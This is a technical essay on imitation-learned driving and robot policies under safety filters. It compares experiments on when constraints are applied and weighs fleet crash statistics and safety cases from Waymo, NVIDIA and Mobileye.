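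A driver waiting to merge has similar hidden habits, but giving an imitator memory can make it drive worse. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that did not receive the route's centre line. Adding the car's past motion to its inputs raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of their training examples to avoid the kind of mistake made by the imitator that could see its own brake light.

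### How far to trust a simulated crash

Replayed traffic can cause crashes that real drivers would avoid. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work that traced the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to traffic that could not react.

This puts policies that depart from the recording at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined method and 40 of adversarial imitation. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of adversarial imitation's, a replayed road user had run into the car after it left its recorded position. If the same proportions hold for the hardest 1% of segments, removing these cases would increase the combined method's advantage over adversarial imitation from 38% to about 55%.

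In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may favour a planner that uses the same model. Such a bias cannot explain the planner's whole lead, because the planner also beat the purely learned ones in replayed traffic. Dauner and colleagues consider the replayed vehicles too aggressive and the reactive ones too passive, so real traffic probably lies between the two.

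The comparisons also rest on frequent failures, many of them minor. A failure rate of 2.45% per ten-second segment means about one failure every seven minutes, and 16 of the 40 failures examined for adversarial imitation were small sideswipes. Lu and colleagues' general test set of 10,000 segments covers about 28 hours of driving, far short of the 3 million failure-free hours needed to show a failure rate below one per million hours. A method that halves the number of scrapes may not reduce rare high-speed crashes, and none of these studies could have detected whether it did.

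The experiments are still good evidence about training, because when researchers change only the objective and keep the data and network the same, as in *ChauffeurNet* and *DriveDPO*, a large difference in simulated failures is hard to attribute to anything else. But the experiments compare imitators with each other, and their human benchmark is weak. The human drivers in NAVSIM have perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but 12,000 four-second scenes amount to at most 13 hours of driving. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the drivers crash less than about once every four and a half hours.

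## Experiments on when constraints are applied

Engineers can apply a safety constraint to an imitator during training, in deployment, or both. The lower-bound example shows that a safety layer added only in deployment can make an imitator drive badly even if it was nearly perfect without the layer. To test whether this happens in practice, Geiger and Straehle used recordings of motorway traffic to compare the same network trained with and without the layer, with both versions driving with it.

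### Motorway driving with a safety layer

The recordings come from highD, a public dataset of vehicles filmed by drones. Geiger and Straehle used about 1,500 drives, each about 20 seconds long, on one straight section of road and kept 300 of them for testing. In the simulation, the imitator replaces one recorded car and controls its acceleration along and across the road, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

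They tried two types of policy. A Gaussian policy spreads its actions around a single acceleration. A normalising flow can give high probability to several different accelerations, such as those for slowing down behind a van and for pulling out to pass it. For each type, they tried five versions of GAIL: plain GAIL, GAIL with a penalty for crashing, GAIL with the layer attached only at test time, and two versions with the layer in place throughout, one certifying safe boxes by their corners and the other by Lipschitz continuity.

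| Policy | Version | Crashed or left the road | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | GAIL | 13% | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Gaussian | GAIL with crash penalty | 22% | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian | Layer at test time only | 0% | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Gaussian | Layer throughout, corners | 0% | 0.59 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian | Layer throughout, Lipschitz | 0% | 0.60 | 1.77 |
| Flow | GAIL | 11% | 0.44 | 1.22 |
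| Flow | GAIL with crash penalty | 11% | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| Flow | Layer at test time only | 0% | 0.59 | 1.72 |
| Flow | Layer throughout, corners | 0% | 0.58 | 1.69 |
| Flow | Layer throughout, Lipschitz | 0% | 0.57 | 1.68 |

The errors are distances between the imitator and the recorded driver over four seconds. The crash figures cover complete drives.

Without a layer, the imitators crashed or left the road about once every three minutes. The crash penalty left the flow policy's crash rate unchanged and increased its final error, and the Gaussian policy crashed more often with the penalty. Geiger and Straehle suspect that their dataset was too small for this method. Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of recordings in their driving study, where a similar penalty reduced failures on difficult segments.

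No version with a layer crashed, whether or not it had trained with the layer. By the rule of three, 300 drives without a crash show only that the rate is below about 1% per drive, or one crash per half hour of driving. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than the crash count, although the count is a useful check on the code.

The layer made the imitation less accurate, and Geiger and Straehle found little difference between adding it after training and training with it. Adding it to the finished Gaussian policy raised the final error by 0.46 metres. Training with the layer reduced that increase by 0.08 metres in one version and 0.01 in the other. For the flow policy, the layer added 0.50 metres, and training with it reduced the increase by 0.03 or 0.04. More than four fifths of the added error therefore remained in every case. Some of it is probably unavoidable, because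 people often follow more closely than worst-case safety allows, and the layer then moves even a perfect copy away from the recorded path.

Geiger and Straehle see the small advantage of training with the layer as a hint that their worst-case theorem also holds on average, but they call the gap "rather narrow". They give no uncertainty estimates in the results or the experimental appendix. If the final error varied from drive to drive with a standard deviation of 1 metre, an average over 300 drives would have a standard error of about 0.06 metres, close to the largest of the four differences. Comparing the versions drive by drive would remove some of this noise, but a second training run could also easily change the averages by a few centimetres.

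The advantage also has to be large enough to justify a lot of computing. Each safe set takes 1.5 seconds to compute, so at ten steps a second, one hour of simulated driving with the layer takes 15 hours on a standard processor. Attaching the layer after training avoids this extra training time.

### Why four seconds are not enough

At ten steps a second, four seconds is 40 steps. In the five-state example with one slip in 1,000 steps, only 4% of cars have slipped by then, and the average car has spent 0.8 of its 40 steps away from the demonstrator's state. The average rises to 19 of 200 steps after 20 seconds and 368 of 1,000 steps after 100 seconds. An experiment that stops after four seconds would therefore miss most of the damage, even if the imitator behaved exactly as in the example.

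Measuring the error at a single duration also cannot show how it grows. Measuring the final error at several durations would still not show whether unfamiliar situations caused the growth, because a constant error in acceleration also makes the position error grow with the square of time. A car whose acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.2 metres per second squared is 1.6 metres out of place after four seconds and 40 metres after 20, even if it never enters an unfamiliar situation.

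The average final error also can't distinguish a severe failure in one drive from a slightly worse position in every drive. If the test-time-only layer had worked perfectly in 299 drives and made the car brake at 6 metres per second squared for the last 2.8 seconds of the other, that one drive would have raised the average by 0.08 metres. An extra error of 0.08 metres in every drive would have raised it by the same amount, but only the single braking failure resembles the stranded car.

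The replayed traffic makes it too easy for a stopped car to recover. Vehicles ahead of it drive away, and Geiger and Straehle remove vehicles from the simulation once they are behind the imitator, so the stopped car is soon alone on the road and can set off again at any time. On a real motorway, it might have to wait for a gap, and the quadratic growth in the example depends on such waits being long.

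The highD results agree with the theorem but do not test its mechanism. To test it directly, researchers could run both versions for 20 seconds, 100 seconds and longer in traffic that reacts to the car. After each action the layer replaced, they could record how long the car took to return to a situation that occurs in the demonstrator's drives. If the theorem describes what happens in practice, cars trained without the layer should take much longer to return, and their disadvantage should grow with the length of the drive.

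### A robot arm pushed off its path

Römer and colleagues came closer to observing the mechanism in experiments with robot arms. They compared their filter, which only brakes the arm along its planned path, with a control barrier function that steers the arm around a moving obstacle.

In simulation, the arm performed three standard manipulation tasks while a ball moved around on the table. It completed 91% of the runs with its usual controller and no filter, and 4% with the barrier function. With braking along the path, it completed 69% when the filter allowed contact only if the arm had stopped, and 72% when the filter allowed contact too gentle to injure a person.

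The fair baseline for both filters is a 70% success rate, not 91%. The controller that reached 91% guides the gripper directly, while both filters work on a version that controls the arm's joints. Converting the policy's outputs into joint movements reduced success to 70% even with the filter switched off. The barrier function therefore cut success from 70% to 4%, and braking did not measurably reduce it.

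The barrier function may have done so badly because it pushed the arm into positions the policy had never seen, or because it kept the arm away from an object it needed to pick up, but we can't tell the reason from these percentages. Success also depends on how a filter turns the planned actions into movement. When Römer and colleagues planned the braking for one action at a time instead of a whole chunk, the success rate was only 41% or 44%.

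Their experiment on a real robot arm offers better evidence about the cause. The arm had to put red blocks into a box while a person picked up the green ones. It succeeded in 24 of 30 runs with braking, 23 with no filter and 13 with the barrier function. Römer and colleagues plotted the gripper's paths over the region that the demonstrations covered. The gripper stayed inside this region with braking, but the barrier function often pushed it out, and the policy then struggled to finish the task.

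The same thing happens in the five-state example when the layer sends the car to the hard shoulder. The arm was not always stranded, however. Its recoveries usually took a few seconds, and it still completed 43% of the runs. Steady recoveries like these would keep the cost from growing with the square of the horizon.

Römer and colleagues did not train a policy with the barrier function in place. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a filter can push a policy into states it cannot handle, but does not test whether training with the filter prevents this.

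*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner on real roads with a fallback layer supervising it. Such a test can show that the combination works in traffic. Testing the mechanism of the lower-bound example would also require training a planner with the layer and comparing it with the original planner on the same routes.

### The same filter, early or late

*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) compares the same filter at different stages, although its policies learn by reinforcement rather than imitation. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's end first. In the asymmetric version, one attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

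Their method first trains a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The playing policy then trains with this filter in place and keeps it during the games. For comparison, they trained policies with four common safe reinforcement learning methods and tested each policy twice, once alone and once with the same filter added only for the games. All the versions then played against one another.

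| How the policy trained | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter added | Asymmetric game, no filter | Asymmetric game, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for each violation | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on violations, adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Limit on violations, constrained updates | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
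| With the filter in place | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

The figures are win rates averaged over five training runs. Policies trained with the filter won far more often than any policy given it after training, and the difference was much larger than the variation between runs.

Adding the filter late made some policies worse and others slightly better. Wu and colleagues write that it changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. That is correct for the symmetric game, where three of the four policies improved slightly, but in the asymmetric game three of the four lost between 10 and 22 points. The policy that lost the most did not become safer, playing 69.7% of its games without a violation before the filter was added and 69.1% with it.

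Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter keeps interrupting it. In the hard-shoulder example, by contrast, the filter intervenes once and the car then stays in a perfectly safe place. Both problems arise because the policy could not learn during training what follows an intervention. The study is therefore good evidence that training with the filter can help, but it does not show that policies get stranded or that the damage grows with the square of the horizon.

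The methods compared also differ in more than when the filter is applied. The four other methods handle violations differently during training, and some were weak players even without a filter. The comparison with the first row is probably the cleanest, because its training also ends at a violation, much like a lost game. Even there, a robot that trains with the filter can practise for longer before it fails, and Wu and colleagues noticed that such robots learned feints and sudden turns earlier. Some of the advantage may come from this extra practice, and a policy would keep that part even if engineers later replaced the filter.

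The robots can also learn from winning and losing, a signal that an imitator lacks. Wu and colleagues extend Oh and colleagues' theorem to games in which both players have perfect filters, but the learned filter was imperfect. Even with it in place throughout, the robots fell, left the field or caused a collision in 10% to 12% of games. The tests on a real robot against a human opponent did not include the policies that received the filter late, so they provide no evidence about when to apply it.

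### Constraints in training only

A car whose policy has learned to respect the constraints might not need a safety layer while driving, which would save computing time and avoid interventions. Cao and Borrelli tested this on a simulated racing track. Their demonstrator is a planning program, and the imitator trains with DAgger. After each ordinary imitation update, the algorithm makes several safety updates. In each one, it takes the network's action for each state in a sample, searches for the nearest action that a safety filter would accept, and adjusts the network towards that action.

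After training, the car drove alone from 120 starting positions per training run.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered demonstrator | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Imitation with a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating imitation and safety updates | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The penalty worked only with a suitable weight. With a weight 100 times larger, violations rose to 20.7%, more than with no penalty. The alternating updates worked well at the two largest weights Cao and Borrelli tried, so this method would need less tuning.

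Copying a safe demonstrator was not enough to produce a safe imitator. The planning program left the permitted part of the track in 26% of episodes. A filter removed all of these violations and added only 0.05 seconds to its lap time, but an imitator trained on the filtered driving still had violations in 6.7% of episodes. The filtered planner is also the study's only test of a filter in operation. The planner had not been adapted to the filter, but it computes a new plan from the car's current state, so it does not depend on having encountered that state before. Adding a filter late should therefore cause far fewer problems for a planner like this than for a network trained only on recordings.

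To find the source of the improvement, Cao and Borrelli took the data that DAgger had collected during one of the alternating runs and used it to train a new network by plain imitation, without any safety updates. This network had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% when they did the same with data from plain imitation runs. The safety updates had evidently helped by changing where the car went during training, and so which situations the demonstrator labelled.

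This agrees with the argument for training with a layer in place, which also depends on the imitator visiting the right states before it is deployed. But it does not test the lower-bound example, because no layer acts on the finished imitator. We also cannot assume that an imitator trained this way would rarely trigger a filter if engineers added one. Although few episodes ended in a violation by the end of training, the filter would have changed the network's action in 6% to 7.5% of the states used for the safety updates throughout training.

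A violation rate of 1% per episode is still high. An episode lasts about a minute, so the car has roughly one violation every hour and three quarters of driving. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

*Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) applies its constraint only during training, using recordings of a person driving on a 29-kilometre road. The training data include only the stretches in which the car followed another vehicle in the same lane. The network plans a smooth curve defined by a few control points, and the curve always stays within the area that these points enclose. The training loss therefore only has to penalise control points that are too close to the lane markings or the vehicle ahead.

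In a detailed simulation of the test car, a network trained by plain imitation drifted out of its lane after a few seconds, while the network with the penalty stayed in. On a set of artificial bends with a vehicle ahead, the network with the penalty also generally got further before leaving its lane or coming within one second of a collision, but it still broke these limits in three scenarios. A penalty in the training loss can make violations less likely but cannot rule them out, so it does not justify Acerbo and colleagues' description of the constraints as "formally guaranteed".

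The penalty may also have replaced much of the imitation. Suppose distances are in metres and the car has a metre to spare on each side of the lane. Planning a control point half a metre off centre then adds about 49 to the penalty, whereas missing the recorded driver's point by half a metre adds only 0.25 to the imitation loss. A network trained this way learns to stay near the centre of the lane whether or not the recorded driver did. This is useful for lane-keeping, but it does not show how the network would behave after a safety layer had moved the car elsewhere.

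### Recording the way back from danger

Another approach changes the recordings instead of the loss or the car. SafeGIL disturbs the demonstrator's actions to push the robot towards danger, and records how the demonstrator recovers. Zhang and colleagues also disturb the demonstrator's actions, but at random, so their recordings contain few close calls. SafeGIL calculates the most dangerous disturbance from an exact model of the robot, and this calculation is practical only for systems with up to five or six state variables.

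*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces this calculation with simulation. At each step, the algorithm simulates hundreds of possible control sequences and estimates which would keep the robot furthest from any obstacle. It then pushes the demonstrator's command in the opposite direction but records the original command, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

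For a simple car with three state variables, the mean squared difference between the approximate and exact disturbances was 0.19. Each disturbance could only be +0.5 or −0.5, so the two methods must have given opposite disturbances in about 19% of the states. The approximation is good enough to produce many close calls, but it does not reliably find the worst case.

They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk between obstacles, with disturbances of up to 70% of the largest command. With 80 demonstrations, the imitator collided in about 25% of runs, fewer than a behaviour-cloned imitator trained on the same number of undisturbed demonstrations. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL had a similar collision rate but reached the goal much less often, because it tended to circle the obstacles or miss the goal. Measuring only collisions would not have shown this failure, and in driving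 it would not show that a car never left the hard shoulder.

Qiu and colleagues also report that adding a safety filter further improved safety and task performance. The filter constrained the imitator only at test time, after it had learned to recover. The result fits the idea that such an imitator copes better with interventions. But a run that ends in a collision also fails to reach the goal, so the filter could have improved both measures by preventing collisions alone.

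An imitator with a safety layer may need different recoveries from the ones recorded. The disturbances push the robot towards obstacles, so the demonstrator shows how to get away from them. A safety layer pushes a car away from danger, sometimes into a safe but unfamiliar place, which is where the car gets stuck in the lower-bound example. Engineers could prepare for this by letting the layer take control at random moments while a person drives on a closed track, and recording how she returns to the lane each time.

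## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no one at the wheel. A record of that size can put an upper bound on the crash rate without a theorem about imitation. But that bound applies to the whole driving system, and the developers who publish their designs do not let a learned planner drive unchecked.

### How developers check a learned planner

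Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision. This resembles the safety layer in the proofs, but Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. The proofs cover any planner because their test of an action is exact. If a network does part of the testing, engineers must also show that it rarely approves a dangerous plan, which is again a claim about rare events.

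The validation layer may also share some of the planner's mistakes. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single large model produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If that model misses a motorcycle, the layer could approve a path through it, unless the layer has other information. Neither post explains how much the layer and the planner have in common or what the car does after the layer rejects a plan.

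Waymo's planner learns partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement in a simulator, where a model called the Critic evaluates its driving. Waymo first trains large teacher models, then trains smaller student models, which fit on the car's computer, to imitate them. A teacher model is a convenient demonstrator because it can label any state the student reaches, as DAgger requires, without putting anyone at risk. But a small imitation error would show only that the student drives about as well as its teacher.

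Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but it now has far more miles of driverless recordings. The Critic searches the driverless recordings for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the planner on those. The driverless recordings presumably include moments when the validation layer intervened. If Waymo trains the planner on what happened next, the planner gets some of the experience that the stranded imitator in the side-strip example lacked, even if the layer was never active in the simulator. Waymo does not say in either post whether it was.

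In the CLA, a production car, NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz run an end-to-end network in parallel with a classical safety stack, a second complete set of driving software (Kani, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*). In a speech transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the network, Alpamayo, learned from human demonstrations and synthetic driving data. A "policy and safety evaluator" gives control to Alpamayo when its confidence that Alpamayo can drive safely is high enough, and to the classical stack otherwise. Huang justifies the second stack by saying that nobody can know the network is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever".

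The classical stack can plan from any position, so it should not get stuck in one that is missing from the recordings. Alpamayo may have difficulty, though, when it takes over again from a position that the classical stack chose. Safety also depends on the evaluator detecting when Alpamayo is wrong. An imitator that has learned to brake only when its brake light is already on could be very confident as it drives into the van. Huang does not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, and neither he nor Kani says whether Alpamayo trained with the classical stack ready to take over.

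NVIDIA classifies the CLA's system as "Level 2++", which is driver assistance, so a person has to supervise it. Its crash record will also reflect how well people supervise it.

Mobileye, the company where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, relies less on demonstrations. Its simulated cars, buses and pedestrians learn through self-play, by interacting with one another. A bound on imitation error does not apply to policies learned this way, because they do not imitate a demonstrator. Oh and colleagues' theorem about reinforcement learning under a perfect filter is more relevant, but it requires the filter during training, and it is unclear from Mobileye's published safety methodology whether the simulated cars train with the safety layer. On the road, that layer is part of a fast system that makes reflexive decisions, while a slower system handles decisions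 that require understanding the whole scene but do not affect safety.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo benefits from this argument because its competitors are adopting such systems. But NVIDIA, which promotes an end-to-end model, also puts a second stack beside it.

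In the simulations of *SafetyNet* (2021), adding a fallback to a learned planner reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. The fallback mainly intervened when the planner's path left the road, ran into an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted path, left too small a gap, or required impossible steering. If a fallback on public roads also prevented 19 out of 20 collisions, the fleet could have a good crash record even with a poor imitator. The crash record is therefore evidence about the planner and fallback together, and learning much about the planner alone would require a count of the fallback's interventions.

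### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo claimed in its 2025 post that its cars, which had by then driven well over 100 million miles, had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Waymo was reporting on its own product, and the post gives no crash counts, confidence interval or description of the human drivers.

The confidence interval matters because serious crashes are rare. Suppose driverless cars had 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. The 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true crash rate could be from 2.8 to 83 times lower than the human one. This would be strong evidence that the cars are safer than the comparison drivers, but much weaker evidence that they are ten times safer.

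The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, object that illegal and careless driving strongly affects human crash statistics. Suppose drunk or distracted people drive 5% of all miles but cause half of the serious crashes. Everyone else then has about 53% of the average serious crash rate, and a car ten times safer than the average driver is only about five times safer than a sober, attentive one. The human figures must also come from similar roads. If they include motorways, robotaxis that stay on city streets may look safer or more dangerous than they are.

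Even so, no experiment on imitation could provide this kind of evidence. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 200 million miles is 8 million hours, well over the 3 million crash-free hours needed to test a target of one crash per million hours. A fleet of this size can therefore test that target for serious crashes, but not for minor ones if they happen more than once per million hours.

Deaths are rarer still, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in America. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this. The figure again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

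Two hundred million miles is too few to show with 95% confidence that automated cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause an average of 2.2 deaths over that distance and would have an 11% chance of causing none. Even if nobody had died, the 95% upper limit would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.1.

Cars ten times safer than human drivers would have a 74% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to show, with the same confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need 42 years to cover that distance.

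These calculations assume that the fleet's driving software never changes, but Waymo keeps retraining its models. A version that drives four million miles a week for ten weeks covers 40 million miles, and zero deaths over that distance would show only that its death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles. The record of earlier versions is still useful if each update changes little or if simulation reliably catches new faults, but relying on simulation makes the claim about the current version depend on the quality of the simulator too.

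A company could try to estimate the death rate from the rate of serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. This works if the cars reduce both rates by the same factor. It may fail if deaths mostly result from the rare emergencies that an imitator is least prepared for.

### When a safe stop becomes an obstruction

Crash rates per mile also don't measure stranding, the main cost in the side-strip example. A car stranded on the hard shoulder drives no miles and may cause no crashes, so it may leave the crash rate unchanged. To reveal stranding, a company would have to report how often its cars stop without finishing a trip, where they stop, and how long they stay there.

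Automated cars are often designed to stop when something goes wrong. In NVIDIA's example, heavy rain affects the sensors, and the system should hand control to the driver and, if it detects significant danger, come to a safe stop. More highly automated cars must be able to reach a "minimal-risk condition" after a failure without a driver's help. A car whose sensors no longer work would have to stop however its planner was trained.

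Cautious rules can also hold up traffic when a car has no learned planner. Mobileye describes a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could appear at any moment. A car prepared for this would have to drive so slowly that it blocked the road. In *SafetyNet*, the fallback layer increased passive behaviour by 29.5% in simulation. Its developers attributed this to more conservative driving, which can happen even when the planner is not lost.

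Redundant sensors can cause unnecessary stops as well. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a report on a talk by Amnon Shashua, gives the example of a car whose camera, radar and lidar can each trigger the brakes, which makes unnecessary braking three times as likely as with a single sensor. Mobileye instead combines a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, so that a failure has to involve at least two of them.

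A stopped car therefore resembles the side-strip example only if the planner could drive the route without the safety layer, the layer moved the car somewhere unfamiliar, and the planner then failed to continue although a safe way out existed. A video of a robotaxi blocking a junction is not good evidence for the theorem's mechanism, because it doesn't show whether all three conditions held. Investigators could find the first action that the layer replaced in the car's log and replay the scene in a simulator with two planners, one trained with the layer and one without it. If only the planner trained with the layer drove away, the stop would be good evidence for the mechanism.

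The length of the stop also matters. A driver in the CLA can take over within seconds, but an empty robotaxi has to return to traffic by itself or with outside help.

### What safety cases argue

Developers base their public safety arguments on a safety case rather than a bound on imitation error. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) defines a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company decides that a system is safe enough to drive without a person. A safety case includes a description of the system, the methods and metrics used to test it, and the results.

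Waymo combines simulation, the Critic's judgements and driving on the road, and releases an updated planner only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the planner would be "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the planner all derive from the same foundation model, so a gap in what that model has learned could affect all three. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of accident, simulated tests cannot show that the planner handles that kind badly. Crashes and near misses on the road provide more independent evidence, but this evidence takes longer to accumulate.

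Mobileye divides the safety argument between perception and driving policy. Perception has a correct answer, since a car is either there or not, so engineers can count errors in recordings from billions of miles driven by customers using Mobileye's driver-assistance systems. Open-loop testing suits perception better than planning, because failing to detect a pedestrian is an error whatever the car does next. However, the recordings were mostly made from positions on the road that human drivers chose. A planner that drives closer to parked vehicles will encounter different scenes, where the perception error rate may be higher.

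Mobileye's target for driving policy is zero crashes caused by the car. It relies on the worst-case proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to argue that its policy meets this target, so it needs statistics only for perception.

NVIDIA follows two international standards that make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by failures, such as a broken chip, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed. Imitation error falls under ISO 21448, because a network that copies its recordings faithfully and still brakes too late has no broken part. That standard requires developers to show that such shortcomings do not create unreasonable risk. A bound on the cost gap could support that case only if they could also show what the cost measures and how small the error is for the complete system on the roads it uses.

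Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers do and also to avoid unreasonable risks, with the company disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. A fleet could halve the number of deaths and still fail the second requirement if its cars sometimes hit stationary lorries that any attentive driver would have avoided.
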